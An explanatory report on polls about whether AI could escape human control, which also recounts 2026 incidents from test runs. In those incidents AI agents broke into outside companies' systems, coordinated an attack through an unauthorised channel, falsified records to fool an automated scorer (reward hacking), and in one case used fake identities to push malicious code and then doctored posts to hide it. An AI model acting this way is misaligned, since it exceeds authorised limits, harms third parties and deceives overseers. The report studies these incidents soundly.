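# Public beliefs about whether AI can escape human control and act against its developers

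## What does it mean to say that AI could escape human control?

Some opinion polls about artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether AI systems could escape human control or act against the companies that build them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by 29 national governments, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this idea in the early days of computing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (systems, such as chatbots, that can do many kinds of task) now lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks to be assessed.

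People answering a poll usually see none of this background. They see one sentence, such as "AI could one day escape human control", and choose an answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The sentence doesn't define AI, control or escape, so two people can choose the same answer with very different events in mind.

### Four meanings of "escape"

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose a hospital has put one in charge of its operating-theatre schedule.

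An AI agent that schedules surgery might misread a date and book two surgeons into the same operating theatre, until somebody notices the malfunction and fixes it. The *International AI Safety Report* treats such errors, like chatbots' citations of court cases that never took place, as reliability problems, separate from loss of control. A patient whose operation did not go ahead might still say that the AI was out of control, and might answer a poll accordingly.

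Now suppose the managers tell the agent to cut waiting times, and it does so by cancelling follow-up appointments that it had no permission to change. The agent has exceeded its instructions in order to hit a target that people set, without any ordinary malfunction. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries commented on, compares this kind of failure to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

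The problem is more serious if the staff withdraw the agent's access and then find that it has opened a second account and continued rescheduling, because the system is now resisting correction. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, emphasize this case because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that only behaves unpredictably. The theory behind this concern does not require malice, and it leaves open whether the system feels or wants anything in the human sense. A system that pursues almost any goal persistently enough will do better at it with more resources and less interference, so it may come to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

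In the fourth version, the agent never disobeys anyone and does the schedule well for eight years. By the time the board wants to turn it off, the clerks who could do the schedule by hand have retired and the systems of neighbouring hospitals depend on the agent, so the board can't. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classes such overdependence as accidental loss of control, which it distinguishes from adversarial loss of control, where an AI system seeks to undermine human control. The remedies differ, with something like a circuit breaker for accidents and an escalating response for an adversary.

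Loss of control means a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. This definition closely follows the wording of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the July 2026 successor to the 2025 document. Both editions distinguish between people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The hospital board has ceded control, while the agent with the second account has begun to undermine it. The 2025 definition gave artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as a person, as its example of such systems, but the 2026 definition drops the example. The 2026 edition also describes two other routes to loss of control: people may deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and AI systems may gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental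 influence.

Definitions differ on how serious a case must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only when regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", and its chapter covers only the active kind. A rogue hospital account that the IT department deletes within the hour would not qualify. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed earlier definitions and found no agreement that a policymaker could work with. Its own scheme, as Uuk and colleagues summarise it, grades cases by severity and by how hard the consequences are to stop. A minor and quickly corrected lapse is a "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent.

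Polls about AI turning on its makers concern something different from loss of control. An AI system acts against its developers when it does something they forbade or did not authorise, without a person directing it to. This can happen on a small scale, for ten minutes, and leave people firmly in charge afterwards. People can also lose control without any AI system disobeying them, as in the hospital board example. Someone can therefore believe in one without believing in the other.

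Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. A fairly clear case is a fraudster asking a chatbot for a convincing letter. A less clear case is what security researchers call prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent reads them and then does something its developers prohibited. This is still misuse because a person directed the agent, even though it seems to an onlooker to have rebelled. Deliberate release is harder to classify because it starts with a human decision but may end with a system that nobody, including the person who released it, can bring back under control.

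In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object more fundamentally that writers seldom define control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. Control also comes in levels and belongs to particular people, so a hospital's management may have it while its patients do not. On this account, loss-of-control scenarios have existed for a long time. This sense is much looser than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, but it may be nearer to what some respondents mean when they say that AI is already out of control.

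### Possible, likely, worrying

A respondent who has decided what "escape human control" means still has three separate judgements to make: whether it could happen, how likely it is, and how much it worries them.

A pollster asks Marta, a fictional respondent, whether AI systems could escape human control. She says yes, because she can think of nothing that rules it out. Asked whether it will happen within ten years, she puts the chance at around one in twenty and ticks "unlikely". Asked how concerned she is, she ticks "very concerned", because she has grandchildren and suspects that nobody could put it right if it did happen.

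Marta's answers are consistent, because concern depends on the size of a possible loss as well as its probability. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect to have. The *International AI Safety Report* describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. Yet three newspapers that each saw only one of her answers could report that she believes AI may escape, that she doubts it, and that it alarms her. Her neighbour could just as consistently think it very likely that people will hand most decisions to machines, and look forward to it.

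Specialists also have trouble with these words. Uuk and colleagues conclude from 19 studies that loss of control is "weakly plausible", by which they mean that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. They state that the phrase is not an estimate of probability, although it sounds like a low one. People who read "plausible" in a questionnaire don't have that definition.

Some questionnaires do measure these judgements separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard, with separate items for perceived risk, confidence and the priority people gave to reducing the risk. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies and found that 88% of the questions dealt with knowledge and beliefs, compared with 4% for emotions and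 7% for behaviour. They also warn against inferring one from another, because what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do.

Answers also depend on the period a question covers. "Could AI escape human control now?" is about existing systems, and a respondent might answer from experience or from the news. "Within ten years" calls for a forecast. "One day" has no end date, so no period without an escape can prove a yes wrong, and a cautious person may say yes simply to avoid ruling it out forever. The same belief can therefore produce different answers. If the chance of escape were a constant 0.5% a year, it would come to about 5% over ten years, which is Marta's figure, and about 22% over fifty. It would pass 50% after roughly 140 years. Marta could then answer "unlikely" for the decade and "likely" for "one day", but she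 could not coherently give the ten-year period a higher probability than the open-ended one.

A pollster who wants a numerical forecast can either fix a date and ask for the probability, or fix a probability and ask for the date. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of AI researchers and the American public on a different topic, machine consciousness, used both methods. Answers of "20%" and "2050" may come from the same belief, but a reader can't compare them without making assumptions about how the risk grows over time.

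### Reading a poll

Whoever answers, the pollster wants to generalise from them to a whole population. In a probability sample every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses at random. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Probability samples cost more and are the exception in this field. Dreksler and colleagues report that 18% of the 112 studies with relevant information used one, while 43% recruited online with no quotas or adjustments at all. (Their database covers 2014 to 2023 and consists mostly of academic work, so commercial polls may differ.)

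Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting the responses. If people without a degree make up 60% of adults but only 48% of the sample, the pollster counts each of them as 60/48, or 1.25, of a person, and counts each graduate as correspondingly less than one. This corrects the balance of education but not differences the pollster didn't measure. For example, people who join online panels may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling, which could bias a poll about AI.

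The margin of error describes how far a poll result might differ from the true population figure because of chance in who was selected. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the conventional 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents and about 6 for a subgroup of 250. Heavy weighting widens it further. The formula assumes random selection, so when an opt-in poll reports "plus or minus 3 points", the figure depends on a model of how the volunteers resemble everyone else. The margin does not include error caused by a misleading question in either kind of poll.

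"Don't know" answers matter a good deal on a subject that many people have never considered. If 400 of 1,000 respondents say AI could escape control, 300 say it couldn't and 300 don't know, the believers are 40% of the sample but 57% of those with an opinion. A poll that offers no "don't know" option pushes the undecided into one of the other groups. This is why Dreksler and colleagues advise looking at the full results and not just the headline.

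Acquiescence is the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement regardless of its content. When a poll asks people to agree or disagree that "AI could escape human control", some of those who agree would also have agreed with the opposite. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, examine an often-proposed remedy, replacing the agree/disagree options with ones that name what the poll is measuring. For example, a poll could ask "How likely is it?", with options from "not at all likely" to "very likely", so that respondents are not asked to agree with a statement.

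A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between options they might otherwise both accept. If a survey asks "Which worries you more, people misusing AI or AI acting on its own?", someone frightened of both can choose only one. The share who choose misuse therefore doesn't show how many are unworried about AI acting on its own. Pew Research Center (2019), a large American polling organisation, uses the term differently, for questions where respondents must answer yes or no to every item on a list and so can say yes to more than one.

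Pew's use of the term comes from a good example of a split-ballot experiment, a survey in which random halves of the sample get different wordings or formats. In the summer of 2018 it asked 4,581 American adults about misfortunes in their families, such as addiction or losing a home. One half ticked all the items that applied, and the other half answered yes or no to each. Because chance alone decided who got which version, a difference between the halves beyond what the luck of the draw would produce must come from the format. (Working out how big that difference has to be takes a separate calculation.)

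To measure change between polls from different years, Pew Research Center advises keeping the wording the same and paying attention to where a question sits in the questionnaire, since earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. If a pollster asks in one year whether AI "could" escape human control and in the next whether it "will", the two percentages may differ even though nobody has changed their mind.

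## What have AI systems done against their developers' wishes so far?

Until the middle of 2026, specialists mostly treated loss of control as a matter for future systems. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, described a broad consensus that general-purpose AI lacked the capabilities for it, but wide disagreement about the next several years. The February 2026 edition kept that judgement about existing systems but added that models were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also reported that models had become more likely to find loopholes in tests and to tell a test from real use, which makes good test results less reliable.

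Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there, would make control much harder to regain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separately measures the skills this requires, including obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model), and keeping the copy running. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, success rates on such tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. However, the tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The models involved in the incidents of summer 2026 are newer than those in the report, so its figures may understate what current systems can do.

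### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Their task came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of characters. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and on a research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

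The isolation failed on both counts. Agents left notes for each other in a software service inside the environment, exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online, and found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the web. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure. Agents also broke into OpenAI's network and had administrator access to a research cluster there by 19 July.

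METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help other agents.

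The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions. METR found clear evidence of this, all of it small-scale trials, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the test's automated scorer, not people.

### Cases at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models got into real systems belonging to a total of three outside organisations. The models were playing a hacking game against a fictional target. The instructions told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic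 and an outside testing firm.

Each of the three incidents involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, took login credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued the attack.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

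AISI's *Incident Report*, also from the summer of 2026, describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

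In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases it thought harm had been only narrowly avoided, because the outcome had depended on a person's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

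### How people regained control

People regained control in all of these cases, though some of them took a long time to notice that they had lost any.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the software service and took it offline. The company rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not grasp the significance of the message board, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes more bluntly that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them.

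At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents in the attack stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR's investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but they don't know which. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by shutting out the remaining agents, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion with its own tests until 20 July, a week after it ended. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

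Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but its staff did not find it until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, only three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

In all of these cases, AI systems did things that nobody had authorised, but none was a loss of control in the sense of having no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face break-in probably comes closest to what *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but possible to interrupt.

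### Why the agents did it

Most of the evidence about the agents' reasons comes from their chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a task. At OpenAI, this evidence points first to unsolvable tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board.

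The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes them as searching for the test's answers. METR concluded that they mainly sought clues about how the scorer worked, since they had already found a way to calculate the flags. They had read a published paper about ExploitGym and reasoned that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended route. METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the technical report, still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver, but adds that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents working on the attack when they already had the correct flag. OpenAI had never switched on a check of how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs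 and passed without attacking Hugging Face.

Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, and OpenAI found that it had become more frequent during the training runs behind the research model. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no tool for setting the time. It gave itself administrator rights and changed the timestamp. The training process rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

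Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were out of bounds. OpenAI describes one that held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused outright, with one writing, "Clearly unethical. We won't." But METR estimates that, of 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

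These explanations deserve some caution. The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

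### A control problem or a configuration failure?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and believes that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. This goes well beyond the consensus of January 2025, but it is one company's judgement, not an international panel's.

Anthropic sees its own incidents differently, as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend). Its models had been told to attack and given false information about where they were. The company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and none tried to escape the test environment or copy itself out. It also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this interpretation, but the facts it gives support much of it, and it acknowledges that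 Mythos 5 went further than it wants a model to go.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

Experimental evidence supports blaming the set-up. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Even a small rate can still matter when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold cut would reduce 700 attackers to seven, and in July a single agent's message started the board that drew in the rest.

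AISI's runs are the hardest to explain by configuration alone. AISI had connected the internet on purpose, so its agents, unlike Anthropic's models, were not misled about the connection. Some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and no one had told the agents to leave real people alone. Yet in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI concludes that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree but do not fully explain it. It is also not certain when the agents recognised that their actions were real, so Anthropic's explanation may still partly apply.

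On balance, poor configuration better explains how the agents got the opportunity than why they took it. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company, and most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined an attack that they had described in their own reasoning as out of scope. A system with no wish to rebel would do the same if it pursued a score persistently and gave too little weight to the limits around it.

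Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the models were. The Hugging Face case doesn't fit that theory well, because the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved, and outside investigators then read the transcripts. AISI has no product to sell, so it would have little commercial reason to stage a stunt.

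It is much less clear how often such incidents happen. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. At AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, roughly one in five, went out of bounds. But AISI counted a wider range of actions, and its runs were not independent, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Neither figure is much of a guide to ordinary use. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

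In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. It reportedly did so because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. This press report offers much less evidence than the technical accounts of the July cases.

Since the July cases all began in tests, the table below counts as "observed" anything that reached real people or systems.

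| Observed | Observed only in tests | Not observed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents breaking into outside organisations' systems without authorisation | Agents falsifying records of their own actions to fool an automated scorer | An AI system that people could not stop or shut out |
| An agent using fake identities to press a real person to approve malicious code (the attempt failed) | Models completing simplified component tasks for self-replication | A model copying itself to outside computers and sustaining itself there |
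| Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack through a channel that their developer had not authorised | An unreleased model failing to stay reliably within its authorised scope | A comparable attack by a public AI product in ordinary use, without a person directing it |

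## How many people think it could happen, and has that changed?

Between mid-September and early October 2026, several American pollsters asked about AI and catastrophe, and each time most people gave the worried answer. The main figures run from 62% to about 80%, but the polls asked about different things. Quinnipiac and Politico asked about human survival without mentioning control. The Associated Press and the research institute NORC asked what the government should do. Only Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI could get out of control.

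The table below draws on a press release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and three news reports. The reports are The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) for Politico's poll, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) for AP-NORC's, and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* for Reuters/Ipsos's. The third column uses the wording of the release and the reports, which paraphrase the poll questions.

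| Poll | Date and sample | Question as reported | Result | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, run by Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate: 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate | Extinction |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% concerned: 38% very, 35% somewhat | Extinction |
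| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October; 3,526 registered voters, online | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes | Control and extinction together |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October; US adults | How important is it for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | About 8 in 10 "extremely" or "very" important | Government priorities |

The Reuters/Ipsos question comes closest to loss of control, but it combines two claims. Someone who thinks that AI could get out of control and wreck the banking system, but not that it could endanger humankind, can't answer it accurately. An earlier poll suggests that such people exist. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% of 4,446 adults surveyed in August 2025 said AI will have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control. Government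 Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that 58% feared AI could risk the future of humankind. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9% of them accepted the first statement but not the second. The first statement is also broader than losing control of an AI system, since permanent mass unemployment would count as an uncontrollable consequence.

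AP-NORC's figure is the highest of the four but the least informative about what people expect, because people can want protection against something they think is unlikely. About as many respondents wanted the government to make protecting the workforce a priority. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the agency that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He seems to have meant his own lack of influence over AI rather than AI escaping its developers' control.

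Quinnipiac measured concern, so its 73% would include people who were very concerned about an escape they thought unlikely. Politico asked respondents to rate the risk instead, and about two in five of the majority it counted as worried chose "moderate", the mildest answer included in that group. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who gave no answer or some other one. The article's title overstates the poll's result, because people can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it.

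Another September poll comes closer to the idea of AI doing things nobody told it to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But even this question is about harm to people in general, and none of the autumn polls described here included a direct question about whether AI systems could act against the companies that build them.

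Far fewer people think that the worst outcome is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June, before the July incidents, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not name AI.

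Jain's "don't care" is one interpretation of that result. A voter who can name only two issues may choose food prices and medical costs because they affect her now, and still care about a disaster that could happen at some unknown time. Or many people may say "likely" to a pollster without believing it firmly enough for it to affect their other views. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a majority of Americans accept that AI could endanger humanity, and in June about a quarter said that it probably would.

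### Who holds the belief

Pollsters have published few breakdowns of the belief itself. The clearest is from Politico, which broke down responses by vote in the 2024 presidential election. The Express Tribune reports that 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump voters. According to Landymore, equal shares of the two groups chose the most pessimistic answer, that this was "almost certain".

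Surveys provide more detail on general attitudes to AI, which are a rough stand-in for beliefs about AI escaping human control. For the March edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll called random telephone numbers and asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults from a probability-based online panel whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative.

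| Group | "Very concerned" about AI, Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Expect a negative impact, Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 39% |
| Democrats | 49% | 41% |
| Independents | 42% | 46% |
| Republicans | 28% | 36% |
| Women | 44% | – |
| Men | 32% | – |
| Four-year college degree | 39% | – |
| No four-year degree | 38% | – |
| Aged 18–29 | – | 47% |
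| Aged 30–49 | – | 42% |
| Aged 50–64 | – | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | – | 30% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | – | 54% |
| Light users | – | 40% |
| Heavy users | – | 29% |

Women are more concerned than men. The gap in the table is 12 points for those who are "very concerned", and it grows slightly, to 87% of women against 73% of men, when the "somewhat concerned" are included. Graduates are no more likely than everyone else to be very concerned, but 86% of them are at least somewhat concerned, compared with 77% of non-graduates.

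The size of the party gap depends on the question. Democrats are 21 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned, but only 5 points more likely to expect a negative impact, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Roughly three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, yet most people in both parties agreed that keeping AI under human control was important. Partisanship seems to affect how strongly Americans feel and what they want done more than whether they see any danger.

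The evidence on age is less consistent. Younger Americans are clearly more pessimistic about AI's effects. The Annenberg survey showed this gradient, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. But concern barely differed by generation in Quinnipiac's survey. Between 35% and 39% of every generation born from 1946 to 2008 were very concerned, as were 31% of people born earlier. Perhaps older people worry about AI as much as the young but have less of their lives left for it to disrupt, or expect more from it in areas such as medicine. These surveys can't confirm either explanation.

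Among heavy users of AI, 29% expect it to turn out badly for the country, compared with 54% of non-users. Worry must explain some of this gap, because it keeps people from using AI, though familiarity may also reassure them. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) reports a June survey of 2,055 UK adults, in which 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, mostly because of worries about privacy and security. Generation Z, the youngest adults in the survey, were more likely than millennials or baby boomers to use AI regularly, but also more likely to see more risks than benefits and to limit their use.

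In the March Quinnipiac poll, half of the people who said they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew "hardly anything". Respondents rated their own knowledge, and only 14% of the sample claimed to know a great deal. Still, the 19-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce in groups of that size. It counts against the idea that alarm about AI comes mainly from people who have never paid attention to it.

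### Outside the United States

There is much less evidence from other countries, and most of it comes from surveys that did not use the American questions. One of the most direct questions about control comes from Russia. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,800 adults that the polling company Russian Field ran with the magazine *Naked Science* from 3 to 6 November 2026. The pollsters asked whether fears that the further development of AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. The newspaper says more than 60% called them justified, but its own figures, 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather", add up to 59%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated, and 10% found it hard to answer.

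This question has an advantage over the American ones because it mentions control and not extinction. It also offers two opposed answers, which guards against people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. But people can call a fear "justified" without thinking that the event will happen.

The Russian results rise steadily with age, from 49% among people under 30 to 68% among people over 60, the reverse of the American pattern. This may reflect a difference between the countries or between the questions, because the American age figures are about harm in general and the Russian ones are about control. A breakdown by age of the Reuters/Ipsos control question would help settle this.

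A smaller Czech poll separates outcomes that most surveys combine. The agency STEM/MARK offered 512 adults a set of possible futures in an online survey, described in Aktuálně.cz's *Skoro třetina lidí očekává, že se AI obrátí proti lidstvu*, which doesn't give the survey dates. Of the respondents, 31% expected AI to escape human control and start acting against people, and another 12% expected people to lose control but AI to benefit humanity anyway. Together, 43% expected loss of control, about twice the 21% who expected AI to remain under human control and do good. The rest expected development to slow sharply or stop (15%), expected no fundamental change (7%) or had no clear view (14%).

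A question that treats escape and catastrophe as one event, as the Reuters/Ipsos one does, would not identify the 12%. With 512 respondents, though, the margin of error is more than 4 points, even before allowing for how the agency recruited them. The optimists in the Czech survey were more often men, people aged 30 to 44, Prague residents and people in richer households. Most optimists (87%) and most sceptics (74%) used AI.

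In the United Kingdom, the King's College London survey repeated an older question, but that question is about risks versus benefits and doesn't mention control. These three surveys are weak evidence about Europe and even weaker evidence about the world, but they suggest that Americans are not the only people who believe a loss of control is possible.

### What has changed since 2023

The fear of losing control of AI is older than any of these polls. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles and found that coverage of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and had consistently been more optimistic than pessimistic. But worries about losing control of AI had grown in the years before the study, as had worries about ethics and jobs. The articles show what journalists and their sources were discussing,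 which may differ from what the public believed, but they do show that the idea was spreading well before ChatGPT was released.

Only repeated questions are much use for tracking more recent change, and most of those measure general attitudes to AI. The most quoted is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in the 30 September release.

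The 11-point rise is too large to be due to chance, assuming the 2025 sample was about as big as the 2026 one. But part of it came from people making up their minds, as the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, "more harm" rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%, and was 61% in September.

Gallup has asked a similar question for longer, and its results put the rise in a different light. Its figure for "more harm than good" went from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but in 2023 it had been 40%. Americans had become less negative about AI and then changed their minds again. Quinnipiac's series begins in 2025, when Gallup's measure was at a low point, so some of its increase may be a return to an earlier level. (Gallup also lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did, and this is one reason why its figures are lower.)

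Young adults are the exception. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

A third poll series also shows a rise before the summer of 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. The increase was again larger among voters under 30, at 13 points. In the United Kingdom, the share of people who saw more risks than benefits in AI went from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, a small rise that may be partly due to chance.

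Answers to questions about catastrophe have changed much less. The best of these questions is the Reuters/Ipsos item on whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA reports that 62% of voters agreed in October 2026, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Government Technology gives 58% for August 2025, but that figure appears to cover all adults rather than voters, so the difference should not be read as a 4-point rise.

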